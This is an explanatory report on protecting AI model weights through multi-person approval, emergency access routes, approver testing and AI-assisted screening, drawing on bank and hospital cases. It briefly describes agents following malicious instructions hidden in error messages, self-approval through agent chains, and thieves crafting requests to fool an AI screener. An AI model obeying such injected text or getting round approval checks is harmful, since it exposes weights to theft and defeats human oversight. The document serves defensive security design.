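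An AI agent needs the same limits and some additional ones. Reviewers can usually tell what an ordinary program will do by reading its code. Reviewing an agent's code reveals much less, because the agent chooses its steps as it runs, partly in response to text it reads. The developer therefore has to rely more on limiting the commands the agent can run and the files it can reach.

Google Cloud applies this idea to an agent that helps engineers repair failing services. The agent can't write its own scripts and can only choose from a fixed set of tools, such as one that restarts a task. Google Cloud also doesn't let it act autonomously on production systems. It says a command may be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. For example, undoing a software update is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new settings. Google Cloud expects to relax this restriction as it gains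 confidence in its agents.

More confidence in an agent's judgment would justify letting it restart more services, but not letting it edit the approval rules. An agent that is very reliable at repairs can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an error message. It can also repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices, so limiting how often it may act is useful even when each action looks harmless.

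An agent should have its own account, with fewer permissions than the engineer who started it, and the log should name both the agent and the engineer. Developers may want to run the agent under the engineer's account because this takes no extra setup. But the agent then inherits all of the engineer's permissions, including any administrator permissions, and the log attributes its actions to the engineer.

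An engineer who starts an AI agent should not count as the independent approver of that agent's requests. Otherwise the engineer could have the agent request a copy of the weights and then approve the request. The system should treat the two as one requester and send the request to someone else. If one agent starts another, the system should trace requests back through the whole chain, so that even a request from the fifth agent is treated as coming from the engineer who started the first.

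Barrett and colleagues also recommend testing an account's permissions by attempting both actions it should be able to perform and actions it should not. A developer can do this in a test environment before giving an agent real credentials. The agent's account should be unable to read raw weights, add an approver, reset a password or turn off logging. If it can do any of these things, the developer should treat the agent as a privileged administrator and withhold its credentials until someone has removed the excess permission.

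## Emergency access without normal approval

When no administrator can act alone, an approver who doesn't answer can delay a developer's repair of a failed service. Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, is a prearranged emergency route that relaxes the normal approval rule, sets off an alarm, and leaves a record. Barrett and colleagues use the term for the extreme form, which bypasses the authorization system completely. A milder form only lowers the number of approvals required.

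Suppose a bank branch runs short of cash on a morning when the head teller, who holds the vault key, is ill. The branch could open the vault in several ways:

- *Break-glass access.* Two other employees together take out a sealed spare key, which they use with the operations officer's combination. The bank's security officer hears about it at once.
- *Expedited approval.* The head teller drives in and opens the vault with the operations officer as usual. The rule stays the same, and people only follow it faster.
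- *A standing exception.* The operations officer, who already knows the combination, permanently keeps a copy of the key. The vault then has no dual control on any day, including days without an emergency.
- *Key recovery after loss.* Nobody can find any key, so the bank calls a locksmith. This restores access that everyone has lost.

An AI developer that lets its on-call engineer skip approval every night has a standing exception, even if its policy calls this emergency access.

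### Spare keys, envelopes and time locks

The OCC's *Cash Accounts* (1990), a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, tells examiners to check that two people control all spare keys to tellers' cash. Each teller normally opens the drawer alone, so emergency access is stricter than normal access, which makes sense because two people who open an absent teller's drawer can vouch for what they found. The FDIC's *Other Assets and Liabilities* (2018) applies the same test to duplicate combinations.

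A combination is harder to lend than a key because the borrower can't give it back. BankersOnline's *Solving Dual Control Problems* answers a bank employee whose branches had too few staff to maintain dual control. The employee proposed keeping combinations in sealed envelopes at a nearby branch, where staff would read out half a combination by phone when needed. The reply calls this "a particularly poor practice" because everyone with access to the envelopes would become a suspect if cash disappeared. It suggests leaving the envelopes with the security officer instead.

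After the phone call, someone who already knew one half and has now heard the other can open the vault alone until the bank changes the combination. The OCC wants banks to change combinations whenever a custodian changes, and anyone who learns a combination in an emergency is in effect a new custodian.

CU Times' *Privileged Password Management Step by Step* (2013), a trade article, describes a similar method for administrators' passwords. Someone writes the password on paper and seals it in an envelope, and an unbroken seal indicates that nobody has released the password. Software can improve on this by letting an engineer use an emergency account without seeing its password. In a draft guide for financial firms, NIST lists this among the features it sought, along with temporary access and automated alerts.

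A time lock keeps a vault shut until a set hour, even for people with the right key and combination. The OCC's checklist includes one and has a second officer check its settings. A robber who kidnaps both custodians at night can't get in, but the bank can't reach the cash until morning either. For an employee locked inside, the checklist includes emergency ventilation and an alarm or telephone, so the person can breathe and call for help while the door stays shut. An AI developer should look for ways to handle emergencies without unlocking the weights.

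Banks sometimes have to repair software in a hurry too. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Advisory on IT Change Management Best Practice in Financial and Insurance Institutions* says that emergency changes, and changes that staff record only afterwards, still need testing and approval. Major migrations can't count as emergencies, even when they are running late. In the United States, FDIC examiners ask whether an auditor or an employee outside daily processing periodically reviews emergency changes to vendors' software.

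### Google's emergency access

Google requires a second person to approve access to its most security-critical systems, even in an emergency (Google, 2024). For sufficiently sensitive services, the requester must also cite an ongoing production emergency. Approved access typically lasts less than a day. A security team audits every grant for the most critical systems, partly to find out what tool would have made the access unnecessary.

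Google makes one exception to its approval rule, for lockouts. If the systems that check engineers' permissions fail, engineers cannot log in to repair them and may also be unable to get a request approved. One person can then use keys that Google stores offline on tamper-resistant hardware. Google logs a complete transcript of the session.

Barrett and colleagues would generally limit break-glass access to the engineers responsible for keeping the service running. They want every use monitored and the mechanism tested regularly to confirm that it works. When break-glass access bypasses the usual device and network checks, they would allow it only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security.

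These rules cover Google's production services in general, so they don't settle how to treat model weights. Google calls emergency grants for its most sensitive roles exceedingly rare but gives no count. Still, its practice shows that a large company can require two people in most emergencies and let one person act alone only in a very specific failure.

### The argument for an emergency route

The case for relaxing approval in an emergency goes roughly as follows:

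1. An outage harms the people who rely on the model.
2. The repair may require an action that normally needs several approvals.
3. The approvers may be unreachable.
4. Waiting for them does more harm than acting without them.
5. So the developer needs a way to act without them.

An outage is rarely a reason to let someone read the raw weights, even though it can do real harm, especially to a hospital or business that has no substitute for the model. Engineers can probably fix most outages by restarting programs, undoing an update or sending traffic to another site, none of which requires a person to read the weights.

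Better staffing can make it much less common for approvers to be unreachable. FDIC examiners consider whether a bank's continuity plans for wire transfers cover missing personnel as well as failed systems. A developer can likewise plan for absences by putting substitute approvers on night duty. Staffing doesn't help if the approval software fails, because that makes every approver unreachable at once.

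Whether waiting for approval does more harm than skipping it depends on what the action could release. Suppose an outage costs $1 million an hour, and waiting for an approver would prolong it by two hours. If the theft of the model would cost $1 billion, as assumed earlier, skipping approval to save $2 million is worthwhile only if the chance that it lets a theft through is below 0.2 percent. A developer shouldn't assume that the chance is that low, because a thief who knows that staff can skip approval during an outage has a reason to cause one. For an action that can't release the weights, such as restarting a server, the risk of theft is close to zero.

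The argument therefore supports emergency routes for repairing the service and the approval system, but not one for reading or copying the weights.

### Which emergencies need the weights

| Emergency | What staff need to do first | Does a person need raw weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Restart, undo an update or reroute traffic | No |
| Loss of a data center | Run the model at another site | No, but the site needs a copy |
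| Suspected theft | Revoke access, cut connections and preserve logs | No |
| Dangerous model behavior | Stop or restrict the model | No |
| Court order | Confirm that it is genuine and what it covers | Possibly, if it demands the weights |

Losing a data center is the hardest case because the developer may need the full model somewhere else quickly. The developer can prepare by keeping an encrypted copy at a standby site, where hardware releases the key only to approved code. Nobody then has to approve a new copy during the outage, but the developer must guard the extra copy all the time. A developer without a standby site should serve fewer users or an older model until the normal number of approvers can examine the request.

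After a suspected theft, investigators need logs and network records more than they need the weights. If a model behaves dangerously, staff can stop it first, then get normal approval to study it through a restricted interface.

A court order may frighten staff into acting quickly, so a thief could use a forged one to get the weights. The developer's lawyers should contact the court directly to confirm the order is real, and the usual approvers should check that any release goes no further than the order requires. If the deadline is too short for this, the lawyers can ask for more time. An order to stop the service doesn't create the same risk of theft, because staff can obey it without releasing anything.

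### One person to stop, several to release

When staff suspect a theft or see a model behaving dangerously, they need to stop something quickly. A sensible rule would let one person pause the service or revoke access, but require several people to approve reading or copying the weights. Unlike a mistaken shutdown, a mistaken release of the weights can't be undone.

Speed also matters more for stopping access than for granting it. If copying the model takes 13 minutes, as in the earlier example, and the person who notices the theft must wait 15 minutes for a second approver, the thief will finish first.

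The argument against letting one person order a stop is that anyone with that power could cause an outage. Google treats shutting down a service as risky and requires a second person's approval. An angry employee could stop the service, or a competitor could pay someone to do it. A thief could also use the power to revoke the security team's access, or to cause an outage that opens the emergency access route.

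An intruder is likely enough to abuse the power to stop the service that a developer should plan for it. Suppose 20 people have this power, and an intruder has a 2 percent chance of controlling each of their accounts during a year. The chance that the intruder controls at least one is 33 percent. If the intruder then causes one two-hour outage at $1 million an hour, the expected cost is about $660,000 a year. The power would still pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion theft by 0.07 percentage points. These figures are guesses, and a developer whose users depend on the model for urgent medical decisions might put the cost of an outage much higher.

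The developer can limit the harm one person could do with an emergency stop by defining it narrowly. One person should be able to pause a service, block outgoing traffic and suspend access grants, but not delete weights, destroy keys, turn off logging or suspend the security team. Deletion can be irreversible, so it should need several approvals even though it doesn't release the weights.

Restarting should take two people, neither of whom ordered the stop. Each stop should alert the security team, and the person who ordered it should lose the power to order another until someone has reviewed the reason. If the review finds that the false alarm was an honest mistake, the developer shouldn't punish the employee, or others will hesitate when they see a real theft. For a planned shutdown, Google's two-person rule is better because nobody needs to hurry.

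### A serving failure at 3 a.m.

Suppose a storage update leaves the serving programs with the wrong address for the weights, and one of the two people who must approve a correction is unreachable. The correction needs two approvals because a false address could make the programs load a tampered model.

- *3:00.* The service fails and the monitoring system wakes the on-call engineer. She restarts the programs and restores their previous version, which takes no new approval, but neither works.
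- *3:15.* She requests a change to the address and links the request to the outage alert. The first approver checks the outage in the monitoring system, without relying on her account, and approves the change. The software calls the second approver, then the substitutes.
- *3:45.* Nobody else has answered for 30 minutes, so the software lowers the quorum from two approvals to one. It does this only when the monitoring system confirms an outage and one independent approver has already agreed. The engineer can't lower the quorum by declaring an emergency herself.
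- *3:50.* The software sends an alarm to all the approvers, the security team and the outside log reader. It then gives the engineer access for one hour. She can switch the address to a storage site on an approved list and restart the service, but she can't read the weights, raise the output limit or edit the list. Anyone who receives the alarm can end her access alone.
- *4:10.* The service recovers. The engineer's access ends immediately, and the software replaces the emergency credential and any other secret she could have seen.
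- *9:00.* The missing second approver, or a substitute, examines the new address. If nobody approves it by noon, the service pauses again, so an emergency change can't quietly become permanent.
- *14:00.* A reviewer who neither made nor approved the request, and who doesn't manage anyone involved, compares the session record with the outage. The reviewer also checks outgoing traffic, looks for signs that someone caused the failure deliberately, and asks why no substitute answered.

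The missing approval added about half an hour to a 70-minute outage. A developer could lower the quorum after ten minutes instead, but then a thief would only need to keep the other approvers from answering for ten minutes. Most of the protection comes from limiting what the access allows. Even a thief who controlled both the engineer and the first approver could only use this route to choose among approved storage sites.

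Replacing the credential matters even if the engineer did nothing wrong, because an intruder might have copied it from her computer. The Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Break Glass Accounts* recommends replacing passwords and secrets after each use and sending real-time alerts for every attempt, including failed ones.

If the first approver had been unreachable too, the address should have stayed as it was. The engineer could still have sent users to another site or an older model. If the approval software had failed, the developer would have needed a way around the lockout, like Google's. For systems that guard weights, a safer version would require two people with separate offline keys and let them repair only the approval software.

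### Having no recovery route

A developer could go further and make the weights unrecoverable if the normal keys are lost. A thief then couldn't trick, bribe or threaten staff into using a recovery route, because none would exist. RAND's highest security level includes a rule on irrecoverable keys.

Nobody can decrypt the weights without the key, so the developer could lose the model. Retraining could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take months, and it wouldn't reproduce exactly the same weights, so staff would have to repeat their safety tests. The developer would also be unable to examine a model that had caused an accident.

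Suppose the only key that decrypts the weights is stored on one chip, which has a 1 percent chance of failing in a year. If retraining costs $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million a year. With two chips in different buildings, each able to decrypt the weights, the chance that both fail is 0.01 percent and the expected loss falls to $20,000. This assumes that the chips fail independently. A faulty update could erase both, so the developer should never update them at the same time.

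A serving site can do without a recovery route because the developer can replace its copy of the weights. If the site's key is lost, staff can delete the useless file and send a new copy with normal approval. The master copy is worth protecting against loss as well as theft, so a split key that several custodians must combine is probably better for it. A developer should give up recovery of the master copy only if it would rather lose the model than accept the remaining risk of theft.

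### Signs that the route is becoming routine

Barrett and colleagues warn that break-glass use can become routine and stop feeling urgent. At Google, a team might review the previous week's uses at its regular meeting.

A team that uses the route every week may stop seeing this as unusual, so someone outside it should also track a few figures. A developer trying to reduce exceptions, as Anthropic says it is, could start with these:

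| Measure | Sign of routine use |
|---|---|
| Uses per month, excluding drills | They rise while the number of outages doesn't |
| Uses with the same cause | Two or more in a quarter |
| Uses while enough approvers were on duty | Any |
| Uses by one person | Far more than the person's share of night shifts would explain |
| Requests for more time | Most uses need an extension |
| Next-day reviews | They are late, or the reviewer took part |

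The thresholds are judgments, and a developer should adjust them to the number of outages it has. If engineers repeatedly use emergency access for the same reason, the developer usually needs a better tool for normal operations. For example, if they keep needing it to correct a storage address, the developer should build a reviewed command that can only make that correction.

Even if no one uses the emergency route, the system may not be working. Engineers may be sharing passwords to avoid the alarm and the review, or the route may have broken without anyone noticing. Regular drills can reveal a broken route, and they should include nights and weekends, when approvers are hardest to reach.

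## How approval becomes a formality, and how to prevent it

An approver who answers the phone at 3 a.m. and says yes while half asleep leaves a perfect entry in the log but adds no protection. This is rubber-stamping, which means approving a request without the means to refuse it. An approver needs four things:

- *Information.* The approver can see what the action will do and can check it against a source that the requester doesn't control. A request that gives only the reason "model evaluation" fails this test.
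- *Time.* The approver can read the request before deciding. Someone who receives forty requests before lunch probably can't.
- *Competence.* The approver understands the action well enough to recognize a bad one. A finance manager can't tell whether a script copies weights.
- *Freedom to refuse.* Saying no doesn't harm the approver's career or friendships. An engineer whose refusal would delay the chief executive's launch may not have this freedom.

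An approval is a formality if any one of these is missing. For example, even an expert with an hour to review a request can't judge it if it omits the destination of the weights.

Rubber-stamping differs from collusion and honest error. Suppose an approver approves a request to copy a model to a server that a thief controls. If she knows this and expects a share of the proceeds, she is colluding. If she checked the address against the developer's records and misread a digit, she made an honest error. If her screen never showed the address, she rubber-stamped the request, however conscientious she is. The log looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Rotation and separate incentives work against collusion, and a second careful reader may catch a misread digit. A second approver with the same screen wouldn't help with rubber-stamping, because he couldn't see the address either.

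### Citibank and Revlon

In August 2020, Citibank was handling payments on a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company. Revlon wanted the bank to pay the lenders interest, which came to $7.8 million according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). Citibank paid the interest but also sent the lenders about $894 million of its own money, which paid off the loan three years early.

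In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York describes how some lenders were exchanging their parts of a loan to Revlon for a new loan. The easiest way to process this in Flexcube, the bank's payment software, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the entire original loan. That triggered the interest payments. Staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank. Otherwise, the software would send the principal to the lenders.

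Citibank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to review such a payment. A maker entered it, a checker verified it, and a senior manager gave final approval. To keep the principal in the bank, the maker had to set three fields to the wash account. He set only one, and the other two reviewers also believed that one was enough.

The Second Circuit called this a ministerial error, so the cause was the maker's honest mistake rather than collusion. The two approvals that followed were close to rubber stamps because neither reviewer knew enough about the software to have a reason to refuse. A fourth person with the same misunderstanding would have approved the payment too. Showing the reviewers how much money was about to leave the bank would have been more useful than adding another person. Anyone expecting $7.8 million would have questioned a total of about $900 million, even without knowing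 what the three fields did.

The same thing could happen with access to weights. Three approvers might all believe that the "evaluator" role only lets a researcher run a model, when it also lets the researcher download it. The approval screen should show what the role allows, such as "can copy 1 TB to any address", as well as its name.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned it, but others kept about $500 million. Revlon's loan was trading at 20 to 30 percent of its face value, so the lenders benefited greatly from full repayment. In 2021 a trial judge let them keep the money under a rule that protects some creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a real debt. An appeals court vacated that judgment in September 2022, holding that the lenders had notice of the mistake and were not yet entitled to repayment.

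The same court then declined to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, American Banker reports. By December, Citigroup, the bank's parent company, had reached an agreement with all ten remaining lenders, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reports that the court dismissed the case after the last of them agreed to return their share of $504 million. The bank took more than two years to resolve the dispute, but it knew who had the money, and a court could order them to repay it. An AI developer that sent weights to the wrong place would have no comparable remedy.

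### An $81 trillion typing error

Citigroup made a much larger mistake in April 2024, when it credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (Irish Times, 2025, reprinted from the Financial Times) reports that a sanctions check had blocked four small payments to an account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in the system, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The screen's amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second person, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error.

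A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. The third employee caught the error because they saw its effect on the accounts, whereas the first two had looked at the entry itself.

No money left the bank. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), Citigroup said that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped the funds from leaving. If so, the bank had a hard limit that worked even when both people failed. A limit on outgoing data can protect model weights in the same way. Without one, catching a mistake after 90 minutes would be too late, since a fast connection can send a 1 TB model in about 13 minutes.

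The Irish Times also reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In each, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. These counts show that large errors can pass a bank's checks repeatedly, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many errors the checkers caught, and banks don't have to report near misses.

### Evidence from hospitals

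Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Only one of the three good-quality studies in that review linked double-checking to fewer errors, according to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

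The most informative numbers for an AI developer come from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in 2016. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses independently, without first hearing what the answer should be. The nurses did this for only 36 doses (1 percent). For 92.5 percent, they did a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something about the medicine before the check. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none.

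Doses with a second check had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 for doses without one. These counts include departures from hospital procedure, so many of the errors were probably minor. The analysis found no statistically significant difference, but its margin of error was wide enough to allow for a modest benefit. The study also included too few independent checks to determine whether they work.

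This study is a good warning about approvals in which the requester explains a request and the approver confirms the explanation. The hospital would have looked very successful if it had only counted signatures, since more than nine in ten required checks took place. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because the nurses were looking for honest mistakes, which were common, while an approver is looking for a theft that may never happen. It is probably harder for the approver to stay alert.

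*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found better results for double-checking in a simulation. Forty-three pairs of nurses were randomly assigned to check medicines either singly or together. Seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked spotted a planted error, compared with two of the 22 who didn't. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than the one in Sydney, but the sample was small, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the error.

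Double-checking may also help only a little when errors are already rare. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Double-checking therefore had a 29 percent lower error rate, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the original researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. The same reduction would matter much more for weights if a single error could release a whole model.

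Regular case discussions had clearer success in six French emergency departments, where doctors presented a case to a colleague for feedback three times a day. The trial randomized when each department did this and covered 1,680 patients. 2 Minute Medicine reports a significant reduction in adverse events, mainly near misses. These discussions resemble a researcher explaining an unusual experiment to a knowledgeable colleague, so the trial supports discussion when the approver's problem is competence. It doesn't show that discussion protects against dishonest requesters, who would use it to mislead.

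### Why nurses skip or weaken the check

Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses don't follow double-checking rules and what might help. Common reasons were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms and the lack of a second nurse. Nurses also skipped checks they thought unnecessary. Earlier research they discuss suggests that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work.

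*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on watching and interviewing staff in children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw little reason to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

An approver may see little need to check a researcher who renews the same access every week, but the researcher's laptop could have been hacked since the last approval. For a renewal, the approver should see what has changed since then, such as a new device, a new destination or a sharp rise in the amount of data leaving. If nothing has changed and the access can't be used to extract much of the model, it would be better to approve a longer period than to require approval every week.

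### When three approvers are worse than one

Adding more approvers to prevent rubber-stamping can backfire if each relies on the others. Suppose one approver who feels solely responsible misses 30 percent of bad requests. With three approvers, each might look less carefully and miss 70 percent. The chance that all three miss a bad request is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which is slightly worse than with one approver.

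If all three had remained as careful as the single approver, they would have missed only 2.7 percent of bad requests. Three approvers beat one as long as each catches more than about 33 percent. People would have to become very careless before adding approvers did harm, but much of the expected benefit can disappear well before that. If each catches 50 percent, for example, the three together miss 12.5 percent.

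These figures are illustrative and assume that the approvers miss different requests. At Citibank, all three people made the same mistake, so the second and third reviews did not catch it.

A developer can reduce this reliance on others by hiding each approver's decision until everyone has decided. It can also give each person a separate question, so that each knows nobody else will answer it. In the earlier example of a new datacenter, one approver judged the need, another the site's security and a third the destination. But then only one person looks for each kind of problem. If that person catches 70 percent of false destinations, the group misses 30 percent of them, even though three people signed. For the most dangerous actions, two people should check the destination separately.

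### Fewer requests and better questions

The most useful remedy is probably to ask for fewer approvals. An approver with an hour a day has one minute per request if there are 60, and six minutes if there are ten. Six minutes is close to the 6.4 minutes that an average second check took at a Sydney hospital. These checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day, so requiring approval for everything can also use a lot of staff time.

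The Sydney study offers some support for being selective. When double-checking was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the others, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the nurse's experience. Nurses may have checked more carefully when they saw a reason to. But because they chose which doses to check, the check itself may not explain the whole difference.

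An AI developer shouldn't let approvers decide which requests to examine, since a thief would try to make a request look routine. The developer can instead replace common requests with reviewed commands that can't release the weights, and keep human approval for the rest. This takes engineering time and works only if the commands are safe.

For the requests that remain, a structured form is better than a free-text box. It should list the file, the amount of data, the destination, the expiry time and the ticket that explains the work. The software should fill in as much as possible from its own records. The approver should have to answer specific questions, such as "Is this destination in the written plan?"

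ECRI, a patient-safety organization, lists a simulation in which second nurses used checklists to look for medicines meant for a different patient. They caught 15 percent of these errors when the checklist didn't prompt them to verify the patient's identity, and 80 percent when it did. Checking a destination against a plan is much like checking a name against a wristband, so the result should apply fairly well there too. It is weaker evidence about judging code, because nobody can list in advance every way a program might leak weights. People also learn to tick boxes without reading, so a checklist should have few questions, each requiring an answer that the approver has to look up.

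### Retyping and calling back

One way to make approvers look up an answer is to have them retype it, as bank regulators once recommended for wires. If the second Citigroup employee had typed the amount from the original payment order into an empty field, the software would have compared $280 with $81 trillion and stopped the payment. In the Revlon case, retyping the settings would not have caught the error, because the reviewers believed the settings were right. They would have caught it by typing the amount they expected to leave the bank, if the software had compared that amount with the actual total.

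When someone asks to copy the weights, the approver should enter the destination and the number of copies from the written plan. Retyping them from the request wouldn't check whether the request matches the plan. Retyping works best for short facts with one correct answer, and it takes about a minute. It can't establish whether a researcher needs the access, and it fails if the requester also wrote the plan.

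A call-back checks whether the request came from the person named on it. A bank that receives an emailed order for a large wire may phone the customer at a number already on file. Someone approving a request for model weights can phone the researcher in the same way. The number must come from the company's directory, because a thief who has taken over the researcher's account would put his own number in the request. Software can imitate voices, so the researcher should also confirm the request on a secured phone of the kind described earlier.

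Like those phones, a call-back doesn't protect against a dishonest researcher. It also interrupts two people, so a developer should reserve it for actions that could release the whole model and for requests that look unusual for the person making them.

### Protecting people who refuse

Better forms don't help an approver who is afraid to say no, but the software can make refusing as easy as approving by requiring one click and a short reason for each. If only refusals need an explanation, approval becomes the easier choice. A third option, "I can't judge this", should send the request to someone who knows more and carry no penalty.

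If the requester appeals a refusal, the appeal should go to someone who manages neither the requester nor the approver, and that reviewer should see the original reason for refusing. Managers should not count delays caused by a reasonable refusal against the approver in a performance review, even if the request turns out to have been harmless.

There is little direct evidence on how well rules against punishing refusal work. Whatever a company promises, employees will give more weight to what happened to the last person who refused. One test is whether anyone who turned down a senior executive's request was later promoted. Protection can also go too far, since an approver who faces no consequences for delays may refuse anything unfamiliar. Appeals help because repeated reversals would show which approvers need training or a different job.

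### Planted test requests

A developer can measure rubber-stamping by planting bad requests and seeing who approves them. For example, the security team might submit a request to copy a model to an address that isn't in the plan. The model file should be a decoy, so approving the request doesn't release any real weights.

If approvers miss 10 percent of such requests, the chance that they catch 30 in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 4 percent. So if none of 30 planted requests gets through, the true miss rate is probably below about 10 percent. More tests give a tighter limit:

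| Planted requests, all refused | Miss rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

"Probably" here means that a higher miss rate would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. Approvers who catch all 30 test requests could still be missing one bad request in 11, which is a high rate when a single request can be for a whole model. A developer that makes 20 full copies a year also can't run 300 tests without overwhelming its approvers with fake requests. One or two tests a month would be more realistic, and 30 results would then take a year or two.

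The result applies only to the kinds of request the team planted, so approvers who catch every false destination may still miss harmful code. The tests must also be hard to recognize, so they should come from real researchers' accounts, with the researchers' consent, and arrive at ordinary times.

*Opioid Room of Horrors* describes an exercise in which participants had to find or avoid eight hazards planted in a simulated hospital room. The median participant managed six, and only 55 percent noticed a documented allergy. Participants did much worse at double-checking, completing a median of one of its seven steps. People in an exercise know something may be wrong, so they may be more careful than at work. Developers should likewise expect approvers to be more careful when they can tell they are being tested.

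A planted request every month or two also gives approvers a reason to look for bad requests, which they might otherwise never see. But approvers may start warning each other about tests if the developer punishes those who fail. The developer should therefore treat a missed test mainly as a sign that the form, the workload or the training needs attention.

A dishonest member of the security team could also exploit the tests by submitting a real request and, if someone refused it, claiming that it was a test. Two people should therefore register each test in advance, and the security team should investigate any refused request that wasn't registered.

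### What a refusal rate can't show

Developers may want to use the share of refused requests as a cheaper measure. Consider two developers that each receive 1,000 requests a year:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests received | 5 | 50 |
| Bad requests refused | 5 | 5 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 45 |
| Refusal rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Developer A's approvers caught every bad request and Developer B's missed nine in ten, yet their refusal rates are identical. A refusal rate doesn't show how many bad requests arrived. A high rate may only mean that the form is confusing, and a low rate could even be a sign of success if staff have learned what approvers will accept and no longer send poor requests.

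Approval times are a little more informative. If someone approves a 500-line program in four seconds, they can't have read it. But a long time proves little, since the approver may have left the request open while doing something else. Recording how often approvers ask questions or narrow a request before approving it also helps, because a refusal rate misses these signs of real review. Approvers can easily fake all of these once they know that managers are watching, so planted requests remain the better measure.

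### AI screening

An AI model could review each request before a person does, much as Anthropic already uses its model Claude in code review. It could read a whole program, compare the stated reason with the ticket, and detect when several small requests add up to a large one. It can do this at any hour, so it could help most where approvers lack time or information.

The danger is that people stop looking once the AI has found nothing wrong. Suppose a careful person catches 70 percent of bad requests and the AI catches 80 percent. Some thieves may also learn what the AI accepts and write a request that always passes it. The results depend heavily on how the person responds:

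| Arrangement | Ordinary bad requests missed | Requests written to fool the AI that are missed |
|---|---|---|
| Careful person, no AI | 30% | 30% |
| AI, and the person stays careful | 6% | 30% |
| AI, and the person catches only 10 percent of what it passes | 18% | 90% |

Adding the AI helps catch ordinary bad requests even if the person becomes careless, but the same carelessness triples the miss rate against a thief who can fool the AI. A developer that looked only at ordinary mistakes would see an improvement and might not notice that it had become much more vulnerable to deliberate theft.

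The AI should be able to block a dangerous request or send it for further review, but its approval should never replace a person's. The human approver should record a first decision before seeing the AI's opinion. The AI can supply facts beforehand, such as the file's size and the account's requests last month, as long as they come from the system's records. The developer should also stop requesters from submitting variations of a request until one passes.

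False alarms may also soon lead approvers to dismiss all of the AI's warnings. If two of 1,000 requests are bad and the AI flags both, along with 5 percent of the good ones, about 50 of its 52 warnings will be false. The developer can adjust the AI to raise fewer warnings, though it will then miss more bad requests, or have it state the specific fact that caused each warning so that a person can check it quickly.

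The improper requests planted to test approvers should include some that the AI is known to approve. If approvers catch 70 percent of these without seeing the AI's opinion but far fewer when they see it, they are deferring to the AI, and the developer should hide its opinion or limit it to factual checks.

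## What RAND's security levels and later standards require

RAND's 2024 study can help a developer judge whether its safeguards would stop the thieves it faces. The study defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop, and lists the measures a system at each level would have. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

### How RAND built the levels

RAND relied mainly on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked in government national security, and six were prominent figures in the information security industry. Four were independent AI experts, and only two specialized in insider threats. RAND warns that not every expert supported every recommendation.

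The experts also helped score how feasible various attacks were for each kind of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores for two attacks on a company's staff help explain where RAND's rules about second approvers begin:

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Bribing staff | Placing a spy as a job candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | 1 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1 | 1 |
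| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 4 | 1 |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in most of their standard operations | 4 | 3 |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 5 | 5 |

RAND generally introduced a defense at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the attack it counters. The score for bribery rises from 1 to 4 at SL3, the first level at which RAND asks for a second person's approval. The scores are rough averages of opinion for a target with only the ordinary protections of SL1.

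RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A security team may adapt them to its own systems, so a developer that says it meets SL3 hasn't necessarily passed any test. An outsider would need to ask which of RAND's measures the developer uses and what it has substituted for the rest.

### SL1 and SL2 let one person act alone

At SL1, a developer lets only relevant groups of employees access the weights, and it logs which account opened them and when. Employees may not share accounts, so each log entry should identify one person. They log in with two factors, which can be as simple as a password and a text message.

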